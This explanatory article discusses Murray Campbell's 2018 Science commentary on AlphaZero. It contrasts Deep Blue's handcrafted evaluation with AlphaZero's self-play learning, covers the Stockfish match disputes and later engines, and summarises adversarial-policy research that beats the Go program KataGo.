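# Murray Campbell's "Mastering board games" (Science, 2018): Deep Blue's co-creator on AlphaZero

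## What did Murray Campbell write, and what was he commenting on?

"Mastering board games" is a one-page article by Murray Campbell, an IBM computer scientist who helped build Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It appeared in *Science* on December 7, 2018 (volume 362, number 6419, page 1118) as a Perspective, the journal's name for a short invited commentary on a paper. Campbell was commenting on *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by David Silver and colleagues at the London company DeepMind. That paper, which starts on page 1140 of the same issue, describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and then beat a champion program in each.

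*Science* also ran a one-page editorial by Kasparov, on page 1087, so the issue has comments from both sides of the 1997 match. The scores in the three pieces differ. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, gives AlphaZero's result against the chess program Stockfish as 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, the score of a 100-game match that DeepMind had reported in a preprint a year earlier. The *Science* paper rests on a longer match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018), DeepMind's announcement of the paper, that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost six. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against DeepMind's own earlier program, AlphaGo Zero.

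Campbell's full text is behind a paywall, but the opening paragraph and the list of 13 references are free to read, and the press published a few more sentences. ZME Science quoted his verdict that the work had ended an era of AI research, and Fortune quoted his call for harder games. Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* paraphrased his case for starting with board games. Campbell also talked to reporters about AlphaZero that month, and some news stories don't distinguish those remarks from what he wrote in the article.

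### Campbell's work before 2018

Campbell studied computing at the University of Alberta, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 1979 and a master's in 1981, according to the university's profile of him, *Deep Blue C:\\* (Lyle, 2019). His master's thesis was about dividing a chess program's calculations among many processors. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he explained that if a program simply gives each processor some moves to examine, the processors do a lot of unnecessary work because none of them has a rough estimate of the position's value. The program does much better if it first establishes some bounds on that value and shares them with the processors. Deep Blue later depended on this kind of scheme to keep roughly 500 processors doing useful work.

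In 1981 he and his supervisor, Tony Marsland, also published a survey of ways to improve alpha-beta search (listed in Chess Programming Wiki's *Murray Campbell*). Alpha-beta search looks ahead through moves and replies, skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. The strongest chess programs still used it when AlphaZero appeared.

Campbell went to Carnegie Mellon University for his doctorate to work with Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who wrote chess programs. His thesis, finished in 1988, took an approach closer to how people think. His program broke an endgame of kings and pawns into parts that barely affect one another, solved each part, and then combined the solutions. The results were good within a certain range, but he later said the method did not carry over to other areas as well as he had hoped.

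Meanwhile he was helping to build chess machines. HiTech, from Berliner's group, had a processor for each square of the board and became the first program to reach senior master level. ChipTest was a rival project that graduate students built from borrowed parts around a chip Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed to search chess moves. Campbell thought he was the only person on both teams. ChipTest grew into Deep Thought, which beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. That win got IBM's attention, and IBM hired the group in 1989.

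Campbell was responsible for much of Deep Blue's evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. He also worked on the search and the opening book, a stored library of first moves. Getting the scores right meant having a grandmaster play the machine and flag its suspicious moves, then tracking down the cause of each one. Campbell called this "a very slow, very painful process" that took most of his time. He therefore knew firsthand how much work AlphaZero had made unnecessary. It has no handcrafted evaluation function, opening book or alpha-beta search.

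### Why study games?

Campbell opens by explaining that AI researchers study games because they are simplified versions of the problems people face elsewhere, but still difficult enough to test both people and machines. He made the same case in Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance*, saying that researchers had never tackled games for their own sake. A game "is a constrained kind of environment where we can make progress," he said, and the experience would help with more complex tasks.

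Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made a version of this argument in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first of Campbell's 13 references. He hoped that work on chess would help solve more important problems, such as routing telephone calls or making logical deductions. He thought chess was a good place to begin because its rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He also pointed out that people generally believe good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

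Chess, shogi and Go are also games of perfect information, meaning that every player can see everything relevant to the next move. In poker, a game of imperfect information, the opponents' cards are hidden. According to Scientific American, Campbell wrote in his article that board games were a logical starting point because this visibility makes them easier to analyze than poker. He had drawn the same contrast in an earlier interview with CIO, a magazine for technology managers, saying that in chess "everything is there right in front of you."

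Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning nothing is hidden from the players, and it has no dice or shuffled cards. Every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, a result Shannon took from the game theorists John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In principle, a machine could determine the outcome of any position by following every line of play to its end and working backward.

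In practice it cannot, because even a game with simple rules can have too many lines of play to check. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give about a thousand possibilities. A game of 40 moves by each side then has about 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years.

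### Programs that people engineered

The next step in Campbell's paragraph is that people had mostly engineered their game-playing programs by hand. Shannon's paper has the two basic parts of such a program in their simplest form. One is an evaluation function. In his illustration for chess, the score of a position is White's total minus Black's, and each side works out its total in the same way:

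total = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Here k, q, r, b, n and p are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns a side has, w is the number of weaknesses among its pawns (doubled, backward and isolated ones), and m is the number of legal moves open to it. If White has given up a knight for two pawns and all else is equal, the score is −3 + 2, or −1, slightly in Black's favor. The weights come from human experience of the game, and Shannon said the 0.5 and 0.1 were only his rough estimates. This is handcrafted knowledge, meaning game expertise that people write into a program as features, weights and special rules.

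A score like this is useless in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to capture one back, the score is nine points higher for White than it will be after Black's move. So the program also needs to search. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions where no exchange is under way. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first. Deep Blue worked on the same principle, but it had a much more detailed evaluation function and special hardware that let it look much further ahead.

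### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

This approach did not work well for Go, because there are too many possible lines of play and it is very hard to write down what makes a position good. Campbell then turns to programs that learn, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo.

AlphaGo relied on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many numbers that a computer adjusts during training. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it used "policy networks" to pick out promising moves and "value networks" to judge positions. The training began with games between human experts. It then used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, in this case wins and losses in games the program played against itself (self-play). AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat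 the European champion 5–0, a result many had thought at least a decade away. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

Campbell emphasizes that AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a program that started with random moves and improved in a loop. It played games against itself using a neural network and a search algorithm. DeepMind's software then adjusted the network to predict both the moves and the eventual winner more accurately, and the search used the improved network to produce better games. The designers also removed the small number of hand-engineered features used in earlier versions, so AlphaGo Zero took only the black and white stones as input. They also dropped "rollouts," the fast random games that other Go programs used to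 estimate who was winning.

After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. The human games were evidently unnecessary, and they may have limited the program. Silver and Hassabis credited the gain to escaping "the limits of human knowledge." But the score alone can't establish that, because the two programs also differed in their networks and their search.

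AlphaGo Zero still played only Go, and it relied on some of Go's particular features. Rotating or reflecting a Go position leaves it essentially the same, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. Chess doesn't allow this, since pawns move in only one direction and castling differs on the two sides of the board. AlphaGo Zero also estimated its chance of winning by assuming that every game ends in a win or a loss, whereas chess games between strong players are often drawn. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which doesn't use symmetry and estimates the expected result with draws included. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except that it scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to each game's typical number of legal moves.

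Campbell's opening paragraph ends with this extension to three games. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each, for about nine hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. The copy that plays chess cannot play Go. Popular Science overstated the result when it described AlphaZero as one network that works for several games.

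### The 13 references

Campbell's reference list covers the same history and adds some programs from outside it. For engineered programs, it covers checkers as well as Deep Blue. The great checkers program of the 1990s was Chinook, from the University of Alberta. In *CHINOOK*, Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) described its opponent Marion Tinsley as "as close to perfection as is possible in a human." Tinsley won a December 1990 exhibition match against Chinook by one win to none, with 13 draws, which was the closest anyone had come to beating him in a match in more than 40 years.

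The list also includes learning programs older than AlphaGo. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned to play backgammon at close to the level of the best humans, largely through self-play. Backgammon is a game of perfect information because players can see the whole board, even though they roll dice. Later, DeepMind built a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, had learned by playing against itself decades before TD-Gammon. Samuel also worked at IBM, Campbell's employer. Learning from self-play was therefore about 60 years old in 2018, but it had not worked well enough in chess to displace the engineered programs.

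The remaining games on the list, poker and the video game StarCraft II, are games of imperfect information. A poker player can't see the other hands, and a StarCraft II player sees only the parts of the map near their own forces. When Silver and colleagues announced AlphaZero, they suggested that their method could potentially master "any perfect information game," a category that excludes poker and StarCraft II.

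## How does learning by self-play differ from Deep Blue's handcrafted knowledge?

Deep Blue and AlphaZero both chose moves by looking ahead and scoring the positions they reached. They differed mainly in where the scores came from. For Deep Blue, people decided what mattered in a position and, for the most part, how much it mattered. AlphaZero learned to score positions from the results of self-play, using a neural network that also guided its search.

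Campbell's source for the "human-engineered" kind of program is *Deep Blue* (2002), a paper he wrote with his IBM colleagues Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu.

### Deep Blue's design

Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 of Hsu's chess chips. One processor searched the first few levels of moves and replies, then handed the resulting positions to the others. Those processors searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which searched the last few levels. A single chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. During the longer searches of the 1997 match, the whole machine averaged 126 million a second.

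In three minutes, the alpha-beta search typically reached a depth of about 12 half-moves, or six moves by each side. It followed some lines much further, using rules the designers had written. For example, if one reply was clearly better than every alternative, the program treated it as forced and searched deeper along that line. Human players can similarly calculate a long series of checks because there are few choices at each step.

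Deep Blue's evaluation function was a far longer version of Shannon's formula, with about 8,000 features. The simplest gave a value to a particular piece on a particular square. Others dealt with king safety, trapped pieces or passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns in their way. Some values changed during the game. King safety matters less once the most dangerous pieces are captured, so the program scaled its value by the material remaining.

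People set most of the 8,000 weights by hand, but automatic methods helped in two places. One program adjusted selected weights in small steps to see where they settled. If a weight never settled, the team suspected that the feature lacked some context and reexamined it by hand. Many of these features concerned how freely the pieces could move. Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, also helped tune the king-safety weights with comparison training, which adjusts an evaluation function until it scores the moves experts chose higher than the ones they passed over. So Deep Blue used some machine learning, but only in a small part of the system, and this part learned from human choices.

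Deep Blue also had a lot of stored information. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from other grandmasters, built most of an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which the team checked with overnight searches. A second book summarized 700,000 games between strong players. When the first book had no move, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and done well with. Endgame databases held the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six. Programs had computed these databases from the rules by working backward from finished games, so they weren't human expertise. They hardly mattered against Kasparov, because only one of the six games came close to needing them.

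### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero has no list of features. As *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* explains, it has one neural network f, whose adjustable numbers are together called θ. Given a position s, the network computes two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, with a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. v replaces Deep Blue's whole evaluation function, while p indicates which moves are worth examining before the program has looked ahead. Training starts with random values of θ, so p and v are useless at first.

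To look ahead, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play and spends more effort on moves that look promising. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network on that position and uses the resulting v to update the average value of every move along the path. At each step of the path, it picks the move with the highest total of

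Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the position, and n is the number of those that then took this move. C sets how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and C is 1.25. A move with P = 0.5 that was tried in 60 of them gets a bonus of 0.10, while a move with P = 0.3 that was tried in only 10 gets 0.34. Of these two, the search will try the second move next unless its average value is more than about 0.24 below the first's.

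After the simulations, each move's share of them becomes its probability in a new list, π. This list is usually better than p because it reflects what the search found. The leading move can also change during the search. In one position from a game against Stockfish, AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed a different pawn to d5.

During training, the program sometimes chooses its move at random in proportion to π, which makes the games more varied. Otherwise it plays the move with the most simulations.

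### What the network learns from a game

At the end of a training game, the rules give the result, z, which is again +1, 0 or −1. For each position in the game there are now two predictions from the network, v and p, and a better target for each: z for the expected result and π for the moves. The training software adjusts θ to reduce the following loss, a number that measures how far off the predictions were:

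loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is the sum, over all moves, of π times the natural logarithm of p, with the sign reversed. It is smallest when p equals π. The third penalizes large values in θ, with c setting the strength of the penalty, and makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

Take a position with three legal moves in a game that the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The network had predicted v = 0.2 and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the search arrived at π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Leaving out the penalty:

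- The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
- The second term is −(0.7 log 0.5 + 0.2 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 0.89.
- The total is 1.53.

The next update pushes v up from 0.2 toward 1, the first move's probability up from 0.5 toward 0.7, and the other two probabilities down toward 0.2 and 0.1. Most of the possible improvement is in v. Even if p matched π exactly, the second term would still be 0.80, because the search was split among the three moves.

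Each update averages over 4,096 positions and changes the network's parameters θ only slightly. The same position, or a similar one, may lead to a win in one game and a loss in another, so the predicted result v moves toward the average. If similar positions led to six wins, two draws and two losses, the best prediction would be 0.4, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

AlphaZero can learn that a passed pawn is valuable without being told. If the side with such a pawn wins more often, the network reduces its error by giving those positions a higher value estimate, v. Deep Blue's team had to find bad scores one by one, whereas AlphaZero gets corrections from every finished game.

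Self-play needs an enormous number of games. DeepMind used 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, to generate them, and another 16 TPUs of a newer type to update the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, or about 300,000 of its 700,000 updates. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google’s 5,000 TPUs." Generating games for the full nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 TPU-hours. DeepMind had replaced years of expert work with a very large amount of computing, though a trained AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play a match.

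In those matches, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million. Position counts are a poor measure of computation, since running a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up handcrafted features. Silver and colleagues suggested that the network may make up for the smaller number of positions by concentrating the search on the most promising lines. They called this "arguably a more humanlike approach" and pointed out that Shannon had proposed it in 1950.

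### How much did people still build in?

DeepMind described its programs as learning *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that this was an overstatement. He was writing about AlphaGo Zero and the AlphaZero preprint in January 2018, eleven months before the *Science* paper.

Marcus treated cognition as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience, but DeepMind's designers also gave their programs the rules, the layout of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same pattern detectors all over the board, so a network that learned to recognize a shape in one corner could recognize it in another.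 AlphaGo Zero also used Go's symmetries.

Marcus compared the Go programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no built-in rules and no tree search. He doubted that the Atari program could have played Go at a high level without changes. If he was right, the Go programs owed part of their success to what people had added. That is plausible, but he had no test to support it. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go, failed and not reported the failure.

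The *Science* paper weakens part of Marcus's case. He had presented the absence of symmetry tricks from the chess program as another choice based on human knowledge of the game, but DeepMind dropped them for all three games, so it wasn't choosing game by game. Even in Go, AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero without using symmetry, which AlphaGo Zero had used in both training and search.

AlphaZero's convolutional network has a built-in assumption that suits Go, where a group of stones follows the same rules wherever it sits and interacts directly with its neighbors. The assumption suits chess less well, because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. DeepMind used the same type of network for chess anyway, and AlphaZero still became superhuman at the game.

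Marcus's point about tree search is much stronger. AlphaZero needs the search both to choose strong moves and to train, because the search produces π, the better target toward which the move probabilities are trained. The search needs the rules to determine the position after each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the effects of moves without having the rules inside its search, but it kept the tree search.

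AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but what its designers built in is quite unlike Deep Blue's 8,000 features. The rules and the search procedure don't specify whether a bishop is worth more than a knight, or who is winning. AlphaZero learned all of that from the games it played against itself. Marcus described the design as a hybrid of deep learning and older techniques, close to what he had been recommending. He objected to DeepMind's interpretation of the design, not to the design itself.

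### Stockfish kept its search and replaced its evaluation

AlphaZero changed both the evaluation and the search, so its victory over Stockfish could not show how much each change contributed. Later versions of Stockfish, which replaced the handcrafted evaluation with a neural network but kept alpha-beta search, come closer to separating the two effects. They are stronger than the programs that copied AlphaZero's whole design. In chess, then, learning made Deep Blue's handcrafted evaluation obsolete, but not its alpha-beta search.

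The change came in August 2020, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported. NNUE is an "efficiently updatable neural network," an idea from shogi programs. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program recomputes only part of the network after each one. This makes the network fast enough to run on ordinary processors inside an alpha-beta search. In 60,000 fast test games against the handcrafted evaluation, the network scored 63%, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected scores.

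Stockfish's first networks learned from millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers added billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's published design. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, a Leela network had rescored all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. Much of the chess knowledge in Stockfish's network therefore now comes from a program that learned by self-play.

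Stockfish kept its handcrafted evaluation for three years alongside its neural network, by the end using it only in positions where one side was far ahead in material. *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers' note on deleting it in 2023, described it as "probably the best of its class." It made up about a quarter of the program's code, and deleting it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo points. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, put the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, which corresponds to an expected score of about 19% against it.

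| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaZero, 2018 | Stockfish, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | About 8,000 features, with weights set mostly by hand | Large network trained by self-play | Small, fast network trained on positions scored by Leela |
| Search | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta |
| Positions per second | 126 million on average | 60,000 | Over 500 million on the best hardware |

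The *Science* paper said that AlphaZero's results cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently superior in chess and shogi. Competition results supported that doubt for a while, with Leela winning two seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), in 2019 and 2020. But Stockfish has won all 12 seasons since, according to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish won the first of those seasons just before it adopted the neural network, so the network can't explain the entire run.

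In the 2026 final, Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless, which also combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network, by 59 points to 41. Leela had finished third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. In Go, by contrast, the strongest programs still use Monte Carlo tree search.

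Hardware makes the comparison harder, because Leela runs best on graphics chips and Stockfish can't use them. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a discussion among chess programmers, Schröder (2026) asked whether TCEC's machines favored Stockfish. Others thought the machines favored Leela, if anything. Jonathan Rosenthal pointed out that Leela's graphics chips were newer and drew up to 4,600 watts, compared with 720 for the main processors. Andrew Grant cited a separate Chess.com competition, where Leela had fallen from first place to fifth in the rapid events even though the hardware had not changed for years. This suggests that the other programs had improved faster.

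Stockfish also still uses human knowledge of chess. Its developers added network inputs for which pieces are under threat in Stockfish 18, from January 2026, and for pairs of pawns in version 19. Deep Blue's team would have recognized these as features. The difference is that training sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how much a threatened knight is worth.

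## Did AlphaZero close a chapter of AI research, as Campbell said?

Campbell wrote that the work on AlphaZero had, "in effect, closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research," a sentence SiliconANGLE quoted on the day DeepMind's paper came out. The chapter was the effort to build programs that outplay people at classic perfect-information board games, such as checkers, chess, shogi and Go. Campbell told Popular Science that the idea of a computer playing a board game went back to 1950, and that getting machines to play these games "better than people" had taken decades of work.

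By that measure, most of the chapter was over before AlphaZero. Chess programs had been stronger than any human for years, shogi programs had recently beaten human champions, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero contributed a single learning method that beat a champion program in each of chess, shogi and Go without expert knowledge of any of them. Until then, each game had needed its own specialists, so researchers still learned something from success at a new one. Afterward, another win at a classic board game would mostly have confirmed that the same method worked, which is why Campbell wanted researchers to move on to different games.

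### The match results

In DeepMind's evaluation, AlphaZero played only other programs: the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, the 2017 champion version of Elmo, and AlphaGo Zero. The time limit was three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish and Elmo ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship, while AlphaZero ran on 44 cores and four of Google's TPUs.

In chess, AlphaZero's 155 wins and 839 draws gave it 574.5 points out of 1,000, or 57.45%. A score S corresponds to an Elo rating difference D of

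D = 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

which gives 400 · log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255), or about 52 points. This seems small. AlphaZero's 61% against AlphaGo Zero in Go comes to 78 points, and winning 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo comes to more than 400. But 84% of the chess games were draws, and each draw pulls the score toward 50%. As a note in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* explains, draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess compared with the other two games. Of the 161 chess games that had a winner, AlphaZero won 96%.

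### The dispute over the 2017 match

DeepMind's first match against Stockfish, reported in the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, had drawn many complaints. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Chess.com a list, which Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on each move, although its developers had put a lot of work into making it recognize critical positions and spend more time on them. The version used was a year old and ran with more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, which stores positions it has already searched, was far too small for that many threads. Romstad thought there would have been many more draws under normal conditions.

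The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) added criticisms from Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He thought the difference in computing power made the match unfair, and he objected that DeepMind had shown none of AlphaZero's weaknesses. AlphaZero won all ten of the chess games DeepMind published.

The match in *Science* dealt with most of this:

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
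|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's setup | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 cores, configured as at TCEC |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo difference | 100 | 52 |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's margin in Elo points fell by about half. The original conditions had probably inflated AlphaZero's margin, but it still won under the new ones. AlphaZero also won further matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a version with a strong opening book. DeepMind released 210 games from the new matches, including some that AlphaZero lost. It published pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) but not the trained program, so outsiders still couldn't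 test AlphaZero.

The hardware complaint is harder to settle, because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero runs poorly without such chips. *A Tutorial for Monte Carlo Tree Search in AI* (Fu, Qiu and Xu, 2024) still described the fairness of the match as disputed. In a DeepMind experiment that gives a rough idea of how much hardware could matter, AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth, according to *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018). A critic who blames the result on hardware would therefore have to argue that AlphaZero's machine was worth more than a tenfold increase in thinking time.

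Campbell's verdict doesn't depend on the exact margin. A program that taught itself chess and only matched Stockfish would still have shown that strong play didn't require handcrafted knowledge.

### Superhuman does not mean solved

A game is solved when someone has established its outcome under perfect play. A program can be superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players, long before its game is solved. Machines overtook people at checkers in 1994, but Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta didn't solve the game until 2007, when they showed that perfect play leads to a draw. Othello is simpler than chess, yet Fu and colleagues could cite only a 2023 claim to have weakly solved it, which means finding the outcome from the starting position and a strategy that secures it.

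Chess and Go are much further from being solved. The averages that Fu and colleagues give for legal moves per turn and turns per game imply 10^58 lines of play for Othello (10 moves, 58 turns), about 10^124 for chess (35 and 80) and about 10^360 for Go (250 and 150). The chess figure is close to Shannon's estimate. Solving a game doesn't require checking every line, but chess and Go have far too many lines for the kind of shortcuts that worked in checkers.

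AlphaZero's match results don't establish what perfect play looks like. Many experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If they're right, AlphaZero made at least one losing mistake in each of the six games it lost to Stockfish.

The press office at *Science* paraphrased Campbell as calling these games "easily solvable." In the technical sense, that is false for chess, shogi and Go. Campbell did not claim this in his own sentence about a closed chapter.

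### The programs that beat KataGo

Research on Go turned out to be less finished than it looked in 2018. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent, the "adversary," by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary could check how KataGo's network responds to any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

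The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a second adversary.

This adversary found the "cyclic attack," which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and leave it open to capture. With enough search to be superhuman, KataGo lost more than 97% of its games against the adversary. Even with 10 million simulations per move, it lost 72%.

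The adversaries are so bad at Go that human amateurs can beat them, yet the adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals. An overall rating like Elo can't represent this circle, because it places all players on one scale. Human experts also learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The attack on KataGo also works against other programs, including Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate study by Timbers and others, in which an adversary won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

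Kasparov had warned of something like this in his *Science* editorial, where he wrote that machine learning systems "aren't perfect, even at a closed system like chess," and would sometimes miss exceptions to their rules.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions that people had written to illustrate the attack. This worked against the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat the improved program. One used a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a network from December 2023. Another used a larger ring and won 56% against a stronger network from May 2024, even with KataGo running 65,536 simulations a move.

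Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses of their own:

- **Repeated training against attackers.** They alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version usually beat the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one beat it in 81% of games when it ran 512 simulations a move. That adversary's training used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program's.
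- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The resulting program played at a professional level, but cyclic attacks still beat it.

The second result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never encounter certain bad strategies, so it doesn't learn to punish them. If they're right, self-play made expert knowledge unnecessary but also left gaps that an expert would notice.

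In the version published in the AAAI conference's proceedings in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of the defenses withstood an adversary that adapted to them. Their tests stopped with KataGo's May 2024 network, so they don't show whether the stronger network available on KataGo's website since March 2026 has the same weakness.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains well ahead of people. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin had a two-stone head start in the first two games, worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin still lost the first game badly, but he won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

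These findings don't contradict Campbell's verdict as a claim about beating the best human players, but they count against any stronger claim that AI had finished with Go. By 2022, researchers had returned to the game to work on a different problem, how to build a program that a much weaker player can't reliably beat, and they still hadn't solved it seven years after AlphaZero's first results.

### A general method, but not a general player

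The word "general" in DeepMind's title describes the learning algorithm, not any trained copy of AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the design remarkable for learning all three games, but notes that it achieved no strict transfer learning, meaning that a network trained on one game couldn't play another well. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and colleagues wrote that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed at "even slightly modified tasks."

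Campbell raised the same problem in June 2019, in Lyle's profile for the University of Alberta. He said many AI systems were narrow and had to be retrained repeatedly for new or changing tasks, which took a lot of time and computation. He predicted that machine learning by itself would not produce "the kind of broader AI that we need," and thought it would be essential to combine it with other types of AI, such as machine reasoning.

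His description of 2019 was accurate, but it no longer fits the leading AI models, which can write programs, answer questions and work through mathematics without separate training for each task. ARC-AGI-3 tests how far this generality extends by putting a player into unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

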